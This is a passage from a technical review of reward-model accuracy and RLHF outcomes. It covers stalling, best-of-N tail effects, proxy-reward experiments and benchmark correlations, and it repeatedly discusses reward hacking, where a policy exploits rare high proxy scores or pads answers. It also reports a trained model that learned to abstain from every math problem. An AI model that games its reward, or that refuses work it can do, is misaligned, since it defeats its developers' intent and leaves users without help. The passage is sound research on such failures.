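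Exchanging the roles of the two reward models in the theorem shows that the policy can get stuck on a common answer that is actually bad if the reward model gives it a middling score. Unlike with reward hacking, the policy may still end up right if training lasts long enough, but a developer with a limited budget will see much the same poor result.

The assumption about feature vectors matters most for real language models, in which similar answers share parameters. If the best and mediocre answers have opposing features, making one more likely makes the other less likely, and Shang and colleagues prove that the policy may then never reach the best answer. If their features are similar enough, making the mediocre answer more likely also makes the best one more likely, and a low score for the mediocre answer can keep the policy from ever reaching the best. So a half-finished proof that needs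 one more step is probably worth rewarding, while an evasive answer that earns partial credit for politeness probably isn't. The theory doesn't provide a way to measure this similarity in a large network, so developers have to find out by training.

### Stalling outside the theorem

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem while trying to teach policies to give up safely in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. In one task, a small neural network moves through a maze. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, a smaller reward $c$ for retreating to an easy-to-reach safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. These scores contain no errors, since they rank the outcomes exactly as the researchers wanted.

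With $c$ at 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO soon produced a policy that always retreated. With RLOO, the same happened at every tested value of 0.3 or more. At 0.2 the policy had some success before progress stopped, and at 0.1 it stopped retreating altogether. RLOO worked when $c$ was below the policy's current success rate. The average reward is at least the success rate, so a retreat that earns less than the success rate has a negative advantage, and the logit updates can't raise its probability. A language model trained with RLOO also came to abstain from every math problem when the researchers rewarded it for admitting that it didn't know the answer.

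Their remedy changes the objective and leaves the order of outcomes alone. It maximises

$$(1-c)\log p_{\text{success}} + c\log(1-p_{\text{error}}).$$

The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so the gradient no longer vanishes when the policy always retreats. On the AIME mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The objective is a special case of the one in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which weights each reward level by the inverse of how often the policy reaches it. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) changes the update instead, giving more weight to answers that are better than average and that the policy was unlikely to produce. So whether a middling score does damage depends on the algorithm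 as well as the reward model.

### Why the highest scores decide the outcome

Stalling concerns the route that training takes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask where training ends up if it succeeds completely. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best attainable policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_{RM}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Because the score is in the exponent, at $\beta=0.1$ an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another has its relative probability multiplied by 2.7, and one that scores 1 higher has it multiplied by about 22,000. Low-scoring answers end up with almost no probability, so how they rank against each other stops mattering.

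To isolate the effect of errors, Zhang and colleagues assume that the ground-truth reward of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model hands out the same set of scores but gives some of them to the wrong answers. The KL divergence then depends only on $\beta$, whatever the errors. The win rate, which is the chance that an answer from the trained policy beats one from the starting policy, is

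$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du},$$

where $g(u)$ is the true reward of the answers that score $u$.

They compare reward models that reverse the order of the answers within the best or worst part of the range and are right about everything else. The formula gives these win rates:

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | KL 0.15 | KL 1.3 | KL 2.4 | KL 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
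| No errors | 100% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Top tenth reversed | 99% | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Top half reversed | 75% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Bottom half reversed | 75% | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Bottom nine-tenths reversed | 19% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Two of these reward models have an accuracy of 75%, but with enough optimization, one produces a nearly perfect policy and the other produces a policy hardly better than the initial one. When the top half is reversed, the win rate rises to about 0.63 and then falls, as is typical of reward hacking.

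The reward models with 99% and 19% accuracy produce the same win rate at a KL divergence of 2.4, and the 19% model is better beyond that. But at a KL divergence of 0.15, training with the 19% model makes the policy worse than no training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs to rank the best answers correctly, and that getting roughly the top 40% right is enough for near-optimal results. This holds for heavy optimization, but after light optimization the policy still gives many ordinary answers, so errors in ranking those matter too.

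The assumption that errors only reassign the same scores also excludes reward models that occasionally give an extreme score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) examines that case. When extreme proxy scores were common enough, the ground-truth reward collapsed under a KL penalty even though the policy stayed close to its starting point. KL divergence averages over all answers, so a policy can exploit a few very high scores while increasing the divergence only slightly.

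### Rubrics that separate the best answers

A reward model needs examples of excellent answers to learn to judge them, but the starting policy rarely writes any. Zhang and colleagues used answers from stronger models to improve rubrics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then compared two strong answers and added or sharpened criteria based on how they differed. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met.

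The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rewards from these rubrics, then had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The accuracy columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences, with ties counted as errors. The pairs of strong answers came from Qwen3-8B, and the weak pairs came from Qwen3-8B-Base before GRPO training.

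| Rubric | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one excellent pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four excellent pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
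| Refined with four excellent pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The second and third rows are the best evidence for the theory. Compared with refinement using a good pair, refinement using an excellent pair gave lower accuracy on weak answers but higher accuracy on strong ones, and it trained a better policy in all three domains. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because the rubrics that trained the best policy were slightly less accurate on strong answers than those in the other row. Accuracy on weak answers also rose between the first row and the last, so this may explain some of the gain.

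GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. This was a deliberate choice to remove disagreement between rubric writer and judge, but it leaves open whether people would see the same improvement. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts, the score rose from 0.300 with the first rubrics to 0.351 with the last. In longer runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained with the first rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with the most refined rubrics held their gains for much longer.

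### Wrong answers with a wide spread of scores

Errors among the highest scores hurt best-of-N in much the same way, though it can't stall, because the policy doesn't change. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. They focus on the case where the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers follow another with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$.

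Going from one sample to two helps if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which for normal distributions means $\mu_c>\mu_w$. For large $N$ the spread takes over. The highest of $N$ normal scores is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins, whatever the means. If wrong answers have the lower mean but the wider spread, selection therefore helps at first and later hurts. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate turning point

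$$N^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

For a reward model called RAMO, scoring answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Yano and colleagues report means of −2.8 for right answers and −4 for wrong ones, with variances of 0.49 and 1.4. The standard deviations are 0.70 and 1.18, so

$$N^* \approx \exp\!\left(\frac{1.2^2}{2\times 0.483^2}\right) \approx 22.$$

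With these figures, RAMO scores a right answer above a wrong one about 81% of the time. On the harder MATH problems, a Skywork reward model with 4 billion parameters does so only about 79% of the time, but its scores vary more for right answers than for wrong ones (a variance of 35 against 22). The theory predicts no turning point in that case, so more samples should keep helping.

The formula gives the point where the two maxima cross, which isn't exactly where success peaks, and it ignores how many of the samples are right. Real scores are also not quite normal. RAMO's scores on GSM8K are skewed towards low values, so extrapolating to the highest scores is risky. In about 71% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined, wrong answers did have the lower mean and the wider spread. But average success usually kept rising with more samples, so many of the turning points must lie beyond any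 practical $N$. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, average success rose from 33.5% with 32 samples to 39.5% with 8,192, although it fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the subset of problems where hacking occurred.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) traces reward hacking in best-of-N to rare, very high proxy scores that dominate the selection. Yano and colleagues add that such scores do no damage if most of them belong to correct answers.

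### Do the results conflict?

Shang and colleagues prove that giving the second-best answer a very low score can help, while Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model must be right at the top of the range. Both hold in the five-answer example because the best answer keeps the highest score. The error stops the second-best answer from competing with the best one, and the final policy still favors the best answer. If the reward model scored the mediocre answer above the best one, the policy would settle at a reward of 0.8 however long it trained.

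The two papers also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues derive a policy from the ground-truth reward that has the highest ground-truth reward of any policy with the same KL divergence from the initial policy, so no error can be beneficial in their setting. An error can help only when training would otherwise take too long to reach a high ground-truth reward. That happens when the policy initially gives a mediocre answer often and an excellent one rarely. If the policy already gives excellent answers fairly often, such an error helps little, and the policy still loses the reward from the mediocre answer early in training.

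More optimization can also turn a benign error into a harmful one. Suppose the policy gives some worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 1 point above everything else. At $\beta=1$, the best attainable policy gives that answer about three times in a million. At $\beta=0.05$, it does so 99.8% of the time. Real training might never sample the answer and so never reward it. A short run with few samples can therefore be safe with a reward model that the policy would exploit in a longer run.

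Ordinary accuracy can also sometimes be enough if optimization is limited. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that if a reward model rarely misranks pairs of the policy's own answers, best-of-N achieves the best possible win rate, provided the developer chooses $N$ well. A reward model with low average error can still rank the top answers badly, as in the one with 99% accuracy and a reversed top tenth, but a well-chosen $N$ stops before those errors dominate. Reward hacking returns with a larger $N$, and they remove it with a variant of best-of-N that limits how strongly selection can favour answers the policy rarely gives.

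## Experiments in which a second reward model stands in for people

To find out whether accurate reward models train good policies, researchers need to measure how good a policy has become. Paying people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training would cost too much, so many researchers instead use a trusted reward model and treat its scores as the ground truth. They train a policy on a different reward model, the proxy, then score the policy's answers with the trusted model.

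*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) took this design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used it to plot true reward against the amount of optimization. The second reward model can score any answer and does so consistently, so researchers can measure accuracy on the policy's own answers without labelling errors. If accuracy then fails to predict how good the policy becomes, labelling errors aren't the reason. Researchers can also train a policy on the ground truth itself to see what a perfect reward model would have achieved.

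### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a different share of the pairs for each model. They used each reward model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They optimized the policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against each reward model with best-of-N ($N$ = 1,280) and separately with PPO without a KL penalty.

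They measured how much of the possible improvement each proxy delivered:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized against the proxy and $\pi^*$ the policy optimized against the ground truth. A value of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the ground truth, and a negative value means that it made the policy worse. For accuracy they used the answer pairs of RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2.

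| Agreement between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line.

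A Kendall correlation of 0.656 means that, of two combinations picked at random, the one with the more accurate proxy has the better outcome about 83% of the time. For PPO the figure is 73%. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, but most researchers would call it moderate or fairly strong.

Accuracy works less well for picking a single reward model, which is what developers mostly use it for. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by the rank, among the nine policies, of the policy optimized against the most accurate proxy. PPO's value of 0.517 is about what it would be if that policy always came second. Choosing a proxy at random would give 0.31.

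The correlations are also less certain than one would expect from 90 combinations, because they come from only ten policies for each method. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.484 for another set of PPO results with the same reward models, also without a KL penalty. They don't explain the difference. A KL penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation to 0.669, perhaps because the policy stayed closer to its starting point, but the mean reciprocal rank fell to 0.396.

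The design probably also makes accuracy look more useful than it is. These reward models differ only in label noise, and more noise both lowers accuracy and does damage in training. Wen and colleagues also kept the labels intact and trained reward models on one tenth of the data, two tenths and so on. The correlation for best-of-N was much lower than for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data, possibly because the accuracies were so close together.

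### Which test pairs predict the outcome

Wen and colleagues used the same ten reward models to test which version of accuracy predicts best. They collected many answers to each prompt, sorted them by true reward, and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs combined a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO pushes the policy further, so more of its answers come from the top of the range. Their finding fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that the order of the best answers matters most under heavy optimization.

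The source of the answers mattered less. Accuracy on answers from the policy itself had a Spearman correlation of 0.644 with the best-of-N outcome, lower than for answers from any of three other language models (0.680 to 0.703). With PPO, the policy's own answers gave the highest correlation of the four, 0.648 compared with 0.527 to 0.603 for the others. Wen and colleagues conclude that testers do not need to sample answers from the policy, although the PPO results slightly favor doing so.

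Accuracy can predict outcomes less well when the test prompts differ from the training prompts. For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, while accuracy on the other four categories had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34. With PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and the mathematics outcome was just 0.145. Best-of-N treats each prompt separately, whereas PPO trains one policy on all of them, so what the policy learns from chat or safety prompts can change its mathematics answers. When GPT-4o reworded a growing share of the test prompts, the correlation between accuracy and PPO outcomes steadily declined, while the correlation for best-of-N was less sensitive to rewording.

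Testers can also collect more answers per prompt. With five answers instead of two, there are ten pairs to compare instead of one, and the correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the variation between random draws of answers. If the total number of answers is fixed, more answers per prompt are usually better than more prompts. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two. When Wen and colleagues simulated annotators who make mistakes and held the number of comparisons constant, extra answers still helped somewhat for best-of-N but had no clear advantage for PPO.

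A reward model is well calibrated if the gaps between its scores match the odds of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, for example, an answer scored 1 point higher than another should win 73% of the time. Calibration error had almost no relationship with the outcome (0.173 for best-of-N and 0.063 for PPO), so better calibration doesn't seem to make a reward model a better training signal, at least among reward models as similar as these.

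### Equal accuracy, different reward hacking

Under one simple assumption, accuracy would tell a developer everything. Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, that both follow normal distributions, and that their variances are $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. If the policy raises its average proxy reward by 1, the true reward then rises on average by

$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}.$$

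Wen and colleagues relate $d$ to accuracy numerically, but the relationship also has a closed form, $d=\cos^2(\pi\cdot\text{acc})$. About a fifth of the gain in proxy reward is real at 65% accuracy, half at 75%, and nine-tenths at 90%. True reward never falls in this model, so reward hacking in the strict sense can't happen.

The best-of-N results didn't follow the curve closely. True reward hardly declined as $N$ grew when the ground truth was the reward model trained without flipped labels, as expected under the assumption. But when the ground truth was the reward model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, true reward eventually fell under nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as some in the first case. The errors can't all have been independent noise, so some must have been concentrated on answers that the proxy scored highly. Accuracy doesn't measure how errors are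 distributed across answers.

### Do moderately accurate reward models train better policies?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that reward models of moderate accuracy trained the best policies. They used PPO to train three small language models of the T5 family to write long answers to factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The finding held for all three language models on all three tasks. To get reward models of different accuracy, they trained each kind for between a few steps and several thousand. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness.

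They suggest that a very accurate reward model leads the policy to overfit, but they didn't test this separately. The reward models that worked best also gave more variable rewards on relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards on factuality. So reward variance might explain part of the result.

There are good reasons to doubt that moderate accuracy is itself an advantage. The reward models that graded the final policies had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, each within about a point of the best proxy for the same task, so their scores are an unreliable measure of true quality. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed and present the main results as surfaces over accuracy and training time, without a margin of error. The highest point of a noisy surface will often fall at moderate accuracy by chance, because many of the reward models are moderately accurate and only one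 is the most accurate.

Wen and colleagues found instead that more accurate proxies gave better outcomes on average. This leaves a weaker form of the paradox, in which the most accurate reward model is not necessarily the best one to train with.

### Testing reward variance

Razin and colleagues designed their experiments to separate accuracy from reward variance, which their theorems link to the speed of training. ArmoRM, a public reward model, stood in for people and relabelled the answer pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The researchers used 80% of the prompts to train reward models and the rest to train the policy. The policy was a supervised fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model.

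The researchers trained one reward model only on pairs written by the policy, one only on UltraFeedback's own pairs, and three on mixtures of the two. A sixth was a flattened copy of ArmoRM, made by multiplying its scores by 0.001 for half of the prompts. This leaves every ranking intact but gives the answers to each of those prompts nearly equal scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
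|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy-written pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Before measuring variance, Razin and colleagues rescaled each reward model's scores to have a variance of 1 across all prompts and answers. The variance column therefore shows the share of the total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, this share is about a quarter, and the rest comes from differences between prompts, which policy gradient subtracts away.

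The researchers trained a policy on each reward model with RLOO, drawing two answers per prompt. After one epoch, which in their software covers half of the prompts, they compared the rise in true reward with the properties of the six reward models other than ArmoRM.

| Property of the reward model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 | 0.714 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.283 | 0.200 |
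| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.507 | −0.543 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.940 | 0.828 |

Each of these correlations is based on only six data points, so a Pearson correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations also depend heavily on the flattened model. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the other five reward models identically, so results from those five can't separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy. Only the flattened model ranks differently on the two measures, and Razin and colleagues built it to do so.

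GRPO's division would also have undone the flattening, whereas the rescaling in this experiment applied one factor to all prompts.

Only one order of the six results fits the published rank correlations. The reward model trained on 50% policy-written pairs helped most, followed by those trained on 75%, 100% and 25%. The flattened model, which ranked answers perfectly but gave almost no signal on half of the prompts, came fifth. The model trained on no policy-written pairs came last. It was right 76% of the time on UltraFeedback answers but only 59% of the time on the policy's own.

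The comparison with ArmoRM is more persuasive, because nobody had altered its scores. In the first couple of epochs, training on the best proxies raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM did, even though ArmoRM's scores defined the true reward. Over six epochs, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies, and in some runs it fell because of reward hacking. At the same level of true reward, a policy trained on perfectly accurate scores had also changed less, as measured by KL divergence from its starting point.

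### How well the variance result holds up

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with the smaller Pythia-1B. The Pearson correlations after one epoch were as follows.

| Experiment | Variance with proxy reward | Variance with true reward | Accuracy on the policy's answers with true reward | Variance and accuracy combined with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
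| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback first | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as ground truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, another way of rescaling scores | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Reward variance reliably predicted how fast the proxy reward rose, which is the most direct consequence of the theory. Its correlation with true reward was much weaker in the reruns (0.26 to 0.41) than in the main experiment (0.83). This makes sense, since a wide spread of scores speeds up training toward whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not that raises true reward. Variance and accuracy combined predicted true reward more consistently, except in the third row, where all five trained reward models had nearly the same variance (0.69 to 0.76), so variance could explain little of the difference between them.

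For the last row, the researchers rescaled the reward models to have the same average variance at the start. Accuracy on the policy's answers then predicted true reward better than the original variance did. With only six reward models, this could be chance, but it is also what one would expect once the models no longer differ in average variance.

### Four public reward models on six policies

The theory also predicts that no reward model suits every policy. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with each of four public reward models, for one pass through the prompts. Before this, the "Fine-tuned" policies had only supervised training on UltraFeedback, while the "Instruct" policies came already trained from Meta. The table shows the rise in true reward.

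| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

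Three reward models each came first for at least one policy, but some of the differences were tiny. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all four results fell within the variation between repeated runs. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best for four of the six policies, so a developer who used it everywhere would have lost little except on the two 1-billion-parameter models without Meta's instruction training. The results also depended on the algorithm, since RM-Tulu-V2-8B's clear lead on the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B disappeared when the researchers switched from RLOO to GRPO.

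The results for RM-Gemma-2B are the best evidence against relying on variance alone. It had the highest reward variance for all six policies and produced the largest rise in proxy reward every time. But it ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' own answer pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other three reward models. Training with it never produced the highest true reward, and produced the lowest for four of the six policies.

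### Leaving harmless errors out of the count

If some scoring errors do no harm in training, a better test would ignore them. Shang and colleagues built such a test from their classification of errors. Each test item has a preferred answer $y^+$ and one or more worse answers $y_k^-$. Harm-aware accuracy is the share of items for which

$$\max_k r_{RM}(x,y_k^-) \;<\; \max\big\{r_{RM}(x,y^+),\; \bar V(x)\big\},$$

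where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of ten answers that the policy wrote to the same prompt. Without $\bar V(x)$, this would be ordinary accuracy. With it, the reward model also gets credit if every worse answer scores below the policy's average. Suppose that the average is 0 and that the reward model gives the preferred answer −0.6 and the worse one −0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would push the worse answer down anyway. The test can be too lenient, since training would push the preferred answer down as well, and that does harm if the answer is excellent.

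Shang and colleagues used RLOO to train four policies against each of 13 public reward models, with three runs per combination and ArmoRM again as the ground truth. They report that harm-aware accuracy usually predicts the rise in true reward better than plain accuracy does, but that the Spearman correlations stay below 0.4 and are sometimes negative. The values below come from their published results for each reward model. The last two columns show how much of the best available gain a developer would have lost by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

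| Policy | Correlation, plain | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, plain | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The improvement comes from the two Llama policies. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base the two measures are almost identical because this policy hasn't had any instruction training. Its average answer therefore scores poorly, and very few of the test answers score below it, so harm-aware accuracy excludes almost no errors. Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write, but this didn't help consistently.

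Plain accuracy predicted much less here than in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The 13 reward models come from different developers and differ in size, training data and method, so one can be more accurate than another and still make worse mistakes. Their accuracies are also close together, between 77.8% and 86.4%. Shang and colleagues measured them on 500 prompts, which gives each a standard error of about 1.7 points, so part of the ranking is noise. Accuracy on prompts from RewardBench 2 predicted even less than accuracy on the training prompts.

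These results also don't show the peak at moderate accuracy found in Chen and colleagues' paper. The second most accurate reward model trained the best version of three of the four policies, and the least accurate one trained the second-best version of OLMo-2-1B-SFT and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

How well a reward model works as a training signal can depend heavily on the policy. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward, whose accuracy of 82.8% is in the middle of the group, raised OLMo-2-1B-SFT's true reward by 0.28, more than any other reward model did. But it lowered the true reward of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by 0.97 and that of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.95, while every other reward model raised both. Its harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (85.0%) as for OLMo-2-1B-SFT (85.4%), so it did not predict the difference.

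### What a simulated person leaves out

A stand-in reward model can share the proxy's faults. If both score long answers higher, a policy that learns to pad its answers will seem to improve, even where a person would see reward hacking. The danger is greatest in Wen and colleagues' design, in which the ground truth and the proxies come from the same language model and the same preference pairs. A stand-in also has one fixed set of preferences, so it doesn't capture the disagreement among people.

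The choice of stand-in can also change the conclusion. When Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the ground truth for Pythia-1B, accuracy on the policy's answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.03 with the rise in true reward. When they used GRM-Gemma-2-2B instead, the correlation was 0.77, higher than the correlation for reward variance. Shang and colleagues checked their results by asking GPT-4-class models to compare the trained policies' answers with the original ones. They found the same broad pattern, so it is less likely to be a quirk of ArmoRM. But these graders are also language models and may share some of ArmoRM's biases.

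The largest policy in any of these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and most had 3 billion or fewer. Razin et al. and Shang et al. also limited answers to 512 tokens, a small fraction of what current models write when they reason through a hard problem. Longer answers give a policy more ways to earn a high reward without being right, so experiments with such short answers may understate how much accuracy matters.

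## Do benchmark scores predict the quality of trained models?

Other researchers have tested the results on practical tasks or asked people to vote, instead of relying on a stand-in reward model. They score a set of reward models on a benchmark, use each one to select answers or train a policy, and check whether the higher-scoring reward models gave better results. Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results well, but predicts policy gradient results much less reliably.

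### Selecting answers with best-of-N

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in this way. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction following. Every reward model scored the same answers, and the researchers graded the ones it scored highest. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average grade. Scores on the benchmark's factuality questions best predicted results overall, and scores on its mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

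The experiment used a fairly weak model to write the answers. In tests with stronger models, so many of the 16 answers were right that the choice between them mattered less. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies where the answers differ enough in quality for the choice to matter.

*ToolRM* (2025) found a similar relationship on tasks that involve calling software tools. Across 11 reward models, six answer-writing models and five test sets, accuracy on a specialised benchmark had an average correlation of 0.84 with best-of-32 results. The averages for individual answer-writing models ranged from 0.62 to 0.94. These high correlations fit the theory, since best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

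### Human votes on policies trained with DPO

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nine times, each time with a different reward model, and had human voters grade the trained policies. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. The top answer became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for all nine reward models.

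The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on such pairs directly. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as reward model training, but replaces the reward model's score with

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which grows as the policy becomes more likely to give answer $y$ than it was before training. Minimising the loss therefore makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

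DPO differs from policy gradient methods such as PPO in two ways that make accuracy more likely to predict the outcome of an experiment. First, the size of the scores has no effect, because the reward model only determines which answers go into each pair. The reward models A, B and C from the first section would all produce the same pairs. Second, the reward model scores answers only before training starts. It never scores the policy's later answers, so the policy can't search for answers that the reward model overrates.

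Frick and colleagues put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes over six days. The accuracy figures below come from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a web article by Frick, Li and colleagues on the same experiment. They cover the harder prompts in the group's benchmark of human preferences.

| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Arena score of the trained policy |
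|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

The untrained policy scored 1178, so training with four of the nine reward models did not improve it. The best and worst policies were 44 points apart, which on the Arena's scale means that voters would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time.

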